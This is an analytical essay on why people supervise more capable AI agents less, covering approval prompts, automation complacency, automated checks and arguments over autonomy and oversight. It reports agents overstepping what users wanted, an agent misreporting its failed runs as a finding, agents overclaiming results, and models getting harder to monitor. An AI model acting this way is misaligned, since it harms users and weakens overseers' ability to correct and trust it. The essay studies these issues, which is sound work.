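Growing trust has the least direct support, because none of these studies tracks the approvals of a fixed group of users over time. Anthropic's experience curve comes closest, but heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. Wilmers and colleagues followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, but this does not show how closely they supervised those tools.

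People may also delegate without much evidence that an agent is reliable. In SWE-chat, vibe coding introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as coding done jointly with the agent, yet vibe coding's share more than doubled. Vibe coders may take on different projects, so the comparison does not prove that delegation caused the vulnerabilities, but reliability alone seems unlikely to explain the growth.

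Products probably account for much of any move toward delegation. Anthropic found more delegation in Claude Code than in its chat products, even with the same model. In Codex, the share of users who used skills, which are saved instructions for a task, rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March and June 2026. A team that has written down how it wants its weekly sales report can delegate the whole report instead of explaining every step each time. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes. Users may therefore delegate more after a product adds such features, without trusting the model any more than before.

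Default settings will make later data harder to interpret. Now that auto mode is the default in Claude Code, a rise in actions taken without user approval may only mean that people haven't changed the setting.

Changes in the kind of work people do can also move the averages. Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Anthropic also found, in a survey of its own engineers and researchers, that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. A programmer who has an agent build a dashboard that nobody had time for before is delegating new work without moving any existing work from collaboration to delegation.

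Harder tasks tend to get less human involvement. Anthropic estimated that, in programs that call Claude directly, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If a company's agent split its actions equally between these two kinds of task, people would be involved in 77% of them. If complex tasks then grew to 80% of its actions, human involvement would fall to 71%, even though the company had not changed how it supervises either kind.

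Changes in who uses AI could affect average autonomy more than changes in what they use it for. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation is unexplained, and some may come from developers who are strict about one activity and relaxed about another. But the result suggests that an influx of cautious or casual users could noticeably change the average. Such influxes are common. OpenAI, for example, reported that 137 times as many non-developers were using Codex on personal plans in June 2026 as in August 2025.

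These explanations do not rule out a role for better models. People may trust an agent more because it makes fewer mistakes, a company may build a product for unattended work because its model can now work without supervision, and users may bring harder tasks because the agent can now complete them. In each case, greater capability would raise exercised autonomy indirectly, through trust, product design or the tasks users choose.

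A vendor could estimate the effect of a better model by giving it to a random half of its existing users, without announcing it or changing any settings, and comparing how often each half approves, interrupts and corrects the agent on similar tasks. None of the usage studies includes such an experiment. OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks with an older and a newer model, changing only the model, but it measured how the agents behaved, not how people responded to them.

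## Why people oversee more capable agents less

Even without a direct experiment, there are reasons to expect people to supervise a better agent less. Checking an agent takes time, and checking a better one turns up fewer mistakes. People also struggle to stay attentive to something that rarely goes wrong. But a better agent may be given more important work, which is a reason to check it more.

### When a review is worth its cost

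Suppose an engineer supervises an agent that maintains a company's database, and can read each command before it runs. On average, reading a command is worthwhile if

p × d × s > c

Here p is the chance that the command would do harm, d is the chance that the engineer would catch a harmful command, s is the harm in dollars, and c is the cost of the review, which is mostly the engineer's time. With invented numbers, if 2% of commands are harmful, the engineer catches half of those, and each harmful command would do $1,000 of damage, a review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs $2.

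The table changes one number at a time and keeps each change in the rows below it.

| What changes | p | d | s | Average saving | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% | 0.5 | $1,000 | $10 | Yes |
| A better model makes fewer mistakes | 0.1% | 0.5 | $1,000 | $0.50 | No |
| The company gives it more important work | 0.1% | 0.5 | $20,000 | $10 | Yes |
| The engineer catches fewer mistakes | 0.1% | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1 | No |

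A more capable model therefore needs less review because it makes fewer errors, but more review because people give it more important work. People who follow this rule end up checking less only if the error rate falls faster than the stakes rise.

In the last row, the engineer has a reason to stop reviewing even though the agent is no safer than it was at the start. Without review, the original agent does an average of 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 of harm per command, and the new one does 0.001 × $20,000, which is also $20. The only reason review is no longer worthwhile is that it no longer works. A more capable agent could directly make review ineffective, for example by writing a long script with techniques the engineer doesn't know. Such a script would also take longer to read, which would raise c.

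The rule assumes that the engineer knows p, but rare harms are hard to learn about from experience. If one command in a thousand is harmful, an engineer who has approved 500 commands has about a 61% chance that none was harmful (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). The engineer could naturally conclude that the agent is safe and switch the approval prompts off. Approving every prompt without reading it would give the agent almost as much freedom, and an employer would be less likely to notice. The engineer may also give too little weight to s when most of the damage would fall on customers.

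### Keeping the right to decide without deciding

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who always signs what a subordinate puts in front of her has formal authority but not real authority.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate have to choose one project from several. Each may or may not find out what the projects are worth. If the manager finds out, she picks the best project for her, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. If neither finds out, they do nothing. The model uses these quantities:

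- B is the manager's profit from her preferred project.
- E is the chance that she finds out what the projects are worth, which depends on how much effort she puts into checking.
- e is the chance that the subordinate finds out.
- α measures how well their interests match. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, she expects a profit of αB. It is above 0 and at most 1.
- g(E) is the cost of her effort, which rises faster and faster as E increases.

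Her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

The first term covers the cases where she is informed and gets B. The second covers those where she is uninformed and approves an informed subordinate's proposal. Raising E slightly makes it more likely that she gets B, but less likely that she gets the αeB she could expect from not knowing and simply approving. She should keep raising E until the extra gain equals the extra cost:

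(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

where g′(E) is the cost of a little more effort. When the subordinate is better informed (higher e) or better aligned with her (higher α), the left side shrinks, so she chooses a lower E. She checks less because she has less to gain from checking.

For example, let B be $100 and let the cost of effort be g(E) = 50E². Then g′(E) = 100E, and the best level of effort is E = 1 − αe.

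| Subordinate | e | α | B | Manager's best E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often uninformed, partly aligned | 0.5 | 0.6 | $100 | 0.70 |
| Better informed | 0.9 | 0.6 | $100 | 0.46 |
| Better informed and better aligned | 0.9 | 0.9 | $100 | 0.19 |
| The same, with higher stakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | $300 | 0.57 |

Between the first row and the third, the chance that she makes an informed choice herself falls from 70% to 19%, so she loses most of her real authority, but her expected payoff rises from about $55 to $83. The fourth row shows that higher stakes can bring back much of the checking, as in the database example.

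If e stands for an AI agent's capability and α for its alignment with its user, the model gives a reason why even careful people would check better agents less. But Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project is never worse for the manager than doing nothing. That is reasonable for choosing between two report layouts, but not for running a command that might erase a database. They note that when one project would lose money, an uninformed manager should approve a proposal only after seeing evidence that it isn't that project. Similarly, an engineer who doesn't understand a script could refuse to run it until the agent shows that a working backup exists.

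They also contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and more checking makes people behave better. In their model, more checking discourages the subordinate from finding things out, because the manager is more likely to overrule him. There is little reason to think a language model loses motivation this way, so their explanation of the manager's effort applies to AI agents better than their explanation of the subordinate's.

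With m identical subordinates, the manager's condition becomes (1 − αe)B = g′(mE), because her effort has to cover all of them. In the third row of the table, moving from one subordinate to five would cut E, her effort on each, from 0.19 to about 0.04. Aghion and Tirole argue that companies should accept some of this overload, since subordinates who expect to be left alone show more initiative. Someone supervising five AI agents loses the same control but probably gets no extra initiative from them.

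Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the manager starts checking only when a proposal arrives, and the project earns nothing while she checks. If money later is worth as much as money now, she should approve immediately when

α / (1 − α) ≥ h × T

where h is the rate at which checking would initially tell her what the projects are worth, and T is how long the project would stay useful. If α is 0.9, the left side is 9. At a rate of once an hour, she should approve a project that is useful for eight hours without looking at it, but check one that is useful for 40. An AI agent waiting at an approval prompt creates the same pressure, because its work stops until someone answers.

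### Attention to machines that rarely fail

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager checks as much as intended, but research on automation suggests that people may check less than they intend to. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine too little because it usually works. If it affects people who supervise AI agents, a fall in p will itself cause a fall in d and make the case in the last row of the database table more likely.

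The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge cited evidence that even highly motivated people can watch for a rare event for only about half an hour. Like the drivers Kaber worried about, operators also lose skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

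Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, calls the same pattern the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more automated and more reliable, its operators become less likely to know what is going on and to be able to take over when necessary. Improving the machine therefore weakens the human safeguard, though the machine and its operators together may still be safer if the machine improves enough.

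Approving an agent's commands differs from watching a control panel because the user has to keep responding to prompts rather than wait for something to happen. But when nearly every prompt is harmless, clicking "allow" can become a habit, and skills can fade in both kinds of work. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some worried about losing technical competence and becoming less able to supervise Claude.

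*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an early experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, tested whether better AI makes people try less. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them recommendations from an AI of randomly assigned quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort and were more likely to accept its choice automatically. They were also less accurate than recruiters with the worse AI, and this effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

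Random assignment makes this better evidence than the usage records, since people who got the better AI did not choose it. It is still a limited guide to agents, because the AI only gave advice and a bad recommendation had little consequence for the recruiters. The result also depends on how good the better AI was. With a nearly perfect AI, a recruiter could accept every recommendation and still be more accurate than one who worked hard with a poor AI.

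### How often testers caught a dangerous command

The most direct figures on d for coding agents come from the experiment that Anthropic used to support its new default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment made for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

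The testers refused the command in only 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check that replaces the user in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check did equally well throughout. In the database example with $20,000 at stake, a 17% catch rate would make a review worth $3.40, and a 5% rate would make it worth $1. A review that costs $2 would therefore be worthwhile early in a session but not after 50 prompts.

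The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but unless the vendor chose the timing at random, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have worked faster and read less from the start.

The artificial setting could bias the overall catch rate in either direction. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to care than an engineer working on a live product. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes can be subtle. The 13.6% figure therefore may not apply to ordinary users. Still, people would have to behave very differently at work for human review to match the automated check on such obvious commands.

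Anthropic's commercial interest in auto mode is another reason for caution, since the company advertises that business customers who adopted the mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. The experiment also counted only missed dangers, not needless blocks, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the ordinary work of Anthropic staff.

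The same article, from March, also reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. Anthropic included some of these cases because an employee had refused the action, so people had caught some of the dangers themselves. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for users who review every action carefully.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not obviously permit deleting its history. Users know what they meant by such a request, while the check has to infer it, which helps to explain why people did relatively well on these cases. The paid testers did not have this advantage, because the projects were not theirs.

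Evidence from real sessions also favours the check, though less decisively. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned these users to a mode, and a model graded the harm. The safety systems may also flag different kinds of session in each mode, which would change the percentages even if the two modes were equally safe.

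### What approval rates can and cannot show

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Neither rate proves that people approve by reflex, because if 99% of the commands are safe, a perfectly careful user should approve 99% of them. The planted command is a better test because the right answer was to refuse it.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to measure real authority is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that a subordinate who knows a project would be refused may never propose it. Similarly, if Anthropic trains Claude to avoid the kinds of command that users reject, the approval rate will rise even if users read every prompt. Users' earlier refusals would still have influenced what Claude does by shaping its training.

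The 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence that attention varies, and the review rule may explain why. A plan contains more to disagree with, but users are also well placed to judge it, and one review can prevent hours of wasted work. Plans also appear much less often, so approval is less likely to become a habit. However, some rejections may just be requests for a small change, so the 39% does not mean that two plans in five were bad.

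An agent can influence even a considered decision more than the user realises. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each specialist analysed a dataset with a coding agent and recommended whether to expand or end a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

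The specialists chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Many had already taken the other side, and the agent's preference made them much more likely to switch. The agent's four preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's separate preference about the recommendation itself had a smaller effect (17 percentage points), which could have been due to chance.

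More than half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a summary of the trial, contrasts these findings with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

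Since both answers were defensible, following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. Aghion and Tirole's manager would do the same if she had little to gain from checking further. But the trial shows that a person can take part in every decision while leaving most of the real authority with the agent. It also casts some doubt on records that attribute most of the planning in Claude Code to users, because a user who accepts the agent's suggestion may look like the one who decided.

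### More output than anyone can read

The database example held the cost of review at $2, but in practice that cost depends on what else the reviewer could be doing. Someone running one agent has time to read its commands, while someone running ten has to ignore the other nine to read one agent's commands. Employees' attention is already the bottleneck for agents at Anthropic.

In their study of the company's staff, Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long each department's employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sets out the results:

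| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer could not read all of the agent's output even without sleeping. Someone who set aside ten hours would get through about 2%. These figures overstate the problem, because much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that nobody needs to read if the result is easy to test. But engineers still cannot oversee the agent by reading everything, so somebody has to choose which 2% to read.

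Agents do little to help supervisors decide which requests need attention. One engineer compared them to children who announce an unopened juice box with the same alarm as a bleeding finger. Hochstein relates this to an older finding from automation research that a machine needs some model of what people are doing and thinking to interrupt them at the right time. If every request looks equally urgent, a supervisor has to either read them all to find the important one or treat them all alike.

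People are also under pressure to answer quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, but an employee who sees ten agents waiting may still feel behind. One employee described a constant pressure to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

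Staff responded partly by spending more time on supervision. Managing agents rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive Claude sessions, and some of this work was building tools so that agents would need less of their attention. For example, they set up an agent to sort other agents' requests by importance, and had one agent review another's output. A person still supervises, but sees only what the sorting and reviewing agents pass on.

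Employees began using a new model for harder problems as soon as it became available, so better models did not simply give them more time to check. In the review rule, harder work would raise p again and probably s too, so the case for review might be as strong as before. But the people who would have to find time for it are already short of attention.

Anthropic's hiring may also affect how well people can review agents in future. Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, while hiring managers put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein worries that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. In 1983, Bainbridge raised a similar concern about plant operators. The operators who monitored the first automatic systems had learned their skills by running plants manually, but their successors would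 not have that experience.

Anthropic is unusual because it makes the agents, encourages its staff to use them and employs people who believe in them, so other firms may never reach 424 hours of reading per engineer. The study is good evidence that a company can run more agents than its people can follow, but it doesn't show that this harms the company, because it doesn't measure how many mistakes got past Anthropic's staff.

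### What an approver adds

Reflexive approval does little to stop harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment, requiring approval from both the automated check and the tester would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. If 0.1% of commands are harmful and each harmful one costs $20,000, stopping those six extra commands makes human review worth about 11 cents per command. At the same rate of harmful commands, a $2 review would be worthwhile only if each harmful command cost at least about $350,000.

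That is probably too pessimistic for people who work on their own projects, because they know what they asked for. They are most useful as approvers when a question depends on this knowledge, such as whether "clean up" was meant to include deleting old versions. For commands that would be dangerous in any project, a thorough automated review seems better than review by a tired person.

The right to refuse can still be valuable when people rarely use it. For example, an approver who learns that last night's backup failed can refuse the agent's next command. If approval prompts are off, the agent may run the command before anyone can intervene. But the right to refuse only helps if the approver realizes that the failed backup matters to the command in the prompt.

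Someone who approves requests by reflex can also make an agent look safer than it is, because an auditor or customer may take the recorded approvals as evidence of supervision. If something goes wrong, the approver may be blamed for a decision that was effectively the agent's. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal specialists that liability should reflect real authority, so a parent company with a few subsidiaries would be more fully liable for them than one with many. By the same reasoning, an employee who approves requests from one agent should bear more responsibility than a colleague assigned twenty.

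Fewer requests could make each approval worth more. Suppose the database agent runs 200 commands a day, of which ten put $20,000 each at risk and the rest $1,000 each, and that 0.1% of each kind are harmful. An engineer who approves all 200 by reflex, with a 5% catch rate, saves an average of $19.50 a day. Even at 10 cents of the engineer's time per click, those approvals cost $20. If the agent asks only about the ten riskiest commands, the engineer can spend $2 of time on each for the same $20. If the catch rate then returns to the testers' early level of 17%, the reviews save an average of $34 a day. A dangerous command left out of the ten will run without human review, so the engineer depends on whoever or whatever picks them.

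## Whether more capable systems warrant more autonomy or more oversight

People tend to supervise more capable agents less, but this doesn't show that they should. If a hospital's diagnostic agent becomes more accurate than its doctors, the hospital could conclude that the doctors should stop overruling it. The hospital could also conclude that the agent needs more checking, because it now influences more serious decisions. Some researchers and companies reject both conclusions and base autonomy on evidence that the agent is trustworthy. Others reject the choice between autonomy and oversight, because an agent can work with less human involvement while other safeguards become stricter.

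### When intervention makes results worse

The case for giving competent agents more autonomy has two premises: the agent does the task better than its human supervisor, and the supervisor cannot reliably tell when the agent is wrong. If both are true, the supervisor's corrections do more harm than good.

Some evidence for this predates today's agents. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse. In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%.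 In one on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

The AI in those experiments was far weaker than current models and mostly gave advice, but a simple formula shows why the pattern could persist. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer changes a share *s* of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers. Accuracy after the review is

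a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

The review therefore improves accuracy only if

r / s > a / (1 − a)

When an AI is right half the time, a reviewer raises accuracy if they are more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. At 83% accuracy, they have to be about five times as likely, and at 99%, 99 times as likely. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from raising accuracy to lowering it as the AI improves.

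An accuracy of 83% is realistic for some difficult work. In a study that Microsoft published in October 2026, its diagnostic system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians investigated simulated patients, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47% (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026).

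If a physician reviewed the system's answers to the hard cases, corrected a quarter of its mistakes and overturned a tenth of its correct diagnoses, accuracy would fall from 83% to about 79%. If the physician corrected the same share of mistakes but overturned only 2% of the correct diagnoses, accuracy would rise to about 86%. The comparison between the system and physicians does not show which kind of reviewer is more typical. This calculation also counts all mistakes equally, and a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent the few fatal mistakes.

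Tests on ordinary office work give much less reason to let agents work unsupervised. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted the same work.

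A person still had to check GPT-6 Astra's work closely. In a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the conclusion would probably have believed it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's general index of capability, so an employer who set autonomy by the index would have given them similar autonomy, yet Fable scored 17 percentage points higher on the work tasks.

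Epoch did give models more autonomy on one task where they had proved competent. Before the October results came out, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing tasks that models can do makes the remaining results look worse, so the test understates how much of Epoch's work models could take over. But the chart task is a good example of how to apply the argument from competence, because Epoch gave up some control of a specific task after seeing good results on it.

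### Higher stakes and more checking

The opposing argument starts from how much damage an agent could do. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risk to people rises as users give up more control. They collected claims about agents from products, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They then sorted the claims by the values at stake, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy, and considered how more autonomy would affect each value.

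For some values, they expect both gains and losses. An accurate agent saves more time when it needs less guidance, for example, but an inaccurate one leaves its user with a longer chain of errors to correct. For safety, security and privacy, they conclude that more autonomy brings more risk. An agent given access to a bank account to shop for its user could also empty the account. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify such risks.

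This analysis identifies what could go wrong but does not measure how often it does, and it concerns autonomy rather than capability. It supports more oversight of more capable agents only if people give those agents more access and more important work, as they seem to do. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the more access an agent has and the higher the stakes, the more harm it can do by acting incorrectly or exceeding its instructions. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right.

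Mitchell and colleagues propose a ban that is harder to interpret than their paper's title suggests. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". But the top level in their table of autonomy levels requires only that a model create and run new code. Claude Code does this even when its user approves every command, so the table seems to count a closely supervised agent as fully autonomous. The ban is more defensible under the definition that mentions constraints. It then means that no agent, however capable, should be able to override the limits people set for it, and Mitchell and colleagues would apply this even to artificial general intelligence.

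Proponents of human control cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the alert with other warning systems and realised it was false. The example supports keeping someone who can stop a machine, but the people who caught this error could check the alert against separate evidence, while a user asked to approve an AI agent's action often sees only what the agent provides.

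AI companies' safety frameworks also require stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Anthropic releases some models in two versions. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that the company made Fable 5.2 available on all paid plans in November but limited the unguarded version, Mythos, to vetted groups.

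These measures mainly restrict who can use a dangerous capability and for what. They do not require an agent to ask for approval more often, so a company can strengthen them while letting its agents run unattended for longer. Anthropic did both in 2026. The frameworks are therefore good evidence that developers think more capable systems need more safeguards, but weaker evidence that developers think these systems should have less autonomy.

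Requiring more human approval can also fail to improve safety, because people may be unable to check everything they are asked to approve. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to check each of the 300 orders an agent proposes in a day. At two minutes each, this would take ten hours. Like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the doctor would probably let most of the dangerous orders through, so patients would wait longer and be hardly any safer.

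The hospital could respond by dropping the checks or by letting the agent order less. If an agent's mistakes would be severe and nobody can catch them, the argument from stakes supports withholding the access that makes those mistakes possible.

### Evidence that an agent deserves trust

An agent can be very good at its work and still exceed its authority or conceal a mistake. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave and why, therefore makes autonomy depend on trust. It asks Claude to give very high priority, during the current period, to not undermining human oversight. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to be able to find and correct.

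Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour improves. Giving them high-stakes power that people could not take back is, in its view, a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. Its policy is that models should never resist correction, which means they will sometimes accept a correction that is wrong. Anthropic hopes the resulting losses are small but acknowledges that they may not be. It accepts them because nobody can yet verify a model's motives well enough to do without the restriction.

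Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set stricter conditions for full autonomy. They consider it undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are both robustly aligned with people's aims and significantly limited. The last condition means that greater capability counts against full autonomy. For agents with less than full autonomy, they want oversight to increase with independence, from periodic review of an agent that does one predictable task to continuous monitoring of a highly autonomous agent, with a way to override it.

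Greater capability can make trust harder to establish. A tester can judge an agent that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with ones people wrote. An agent that manages a long project has to balance competing aims and revise its plans as conditions change, and people may not be able to judge whether its choices were good. The more complicated the goals an agent can pursue, the more effort it takes to verify that it pursues them as intended.

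Overreach rose with one of OpenAI's more capable models and fell with the next, which supports the distinction between capability and trustworthiness. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model its most aligned and says users can therefore delegate to it with more confidence. OpenAI based one of its tests on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face. Tests of whether a model respects limits are much more relevant to deciding how much to delegate than mathematics scores are. But OpenAI sells the model, so a customer with a lot at stake would want someone else to repeat the tests.

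An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for oversight. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

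A record of good behaviour is better evidence, but it takes a long time to build when the harm is rare. An agent that did serious harm once in every 10,000 actions would have about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 actions without doing any (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05), so a company would need about 30,000 harmless actions to rule out such an agent with 95% confidence. At 200 actions a day, this would take 150 days, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

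A developer could collect the same number of actions from all its customers within hours, but most of those actions would come from other kinds of work. A clean record in fixing websites is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a payroll. The actions also have to resemble what the agent would do with more autonomy, and an agent that has always needed approval has no record of working without it.

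Reading a model's reasoning could provide evidence faster. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can search this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) judged this method promising but imperfect, and warned that developers' choices could easily weaken it.

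Models now seem to be getting harder to monitor. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that pre-release tests showed a decline in several of the properties that make monitoring possible. Broadly, models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. The institute had predicted such a decline in May in *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 expert interviews. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties have since weakened faster than the institute expected.

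Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an agent's actions look harmless and its reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. If an agent deletes a database, a monitor can detect it from the command alone. But if the agent picks a biased set of studies for a report, each search may look reasonable, and only the reasoning would show why the agent left out other studies.

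A policy of widening autonomy as trust grows implies that if new models become more capable while the evidence about them gets worse, their autonomy should stay the same or shrink. Developers may be reluctant to draw that conclusion about their own products. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholar Christoph Winter argues that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

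### Changing the form of oversight

Approving each step is only one way to oversee an agent. A person or program can monitor the agent and stop it, an administrator can limit what it can access, a designer can make its actions easy to undo, and another AI system can review its commands. With these safeguards, an agent can involve its user less, and so have more autonomy, while being under more oversight.

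Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code lends some support to this approach, since experienced users approved more actions in advance but also interrupted more often. According to the summary *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), the study urges policymakers to focus on enabling people to intervene rather than on imposing rigid controls. The summary also notes that most agent actions were low-risk, so few probably need individual approval.

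Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil observe in *Separating Capability from Permission* that once people stop supervising individual steps, failures come more often from errors in the design or specification than from errors in carrying out the work. Suppose a shop lets an agent reorder stock within a monthly budget, without approval for each order. If nobody remembers to lower the budget after Christmas, the agent can overfill the warehouse without breaking a rule.

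Automated reviewers can also be wrong. AISI describes a typical setup in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The monitor becomes less useful if that reasoning becomes less informative. It may also have the same blind spots as the agent, especially if both use the same model. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a reviewer built on the agent's own model might approve work that a person would send back.

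Shared blind spots can greatly reduce the benefit of a second reviewer. If two automated reviewers each miss 11% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only about 1.2% (0.11 × 0.11). If they miss the same commands, together they still miss 11%, the same as one reviewer alone.

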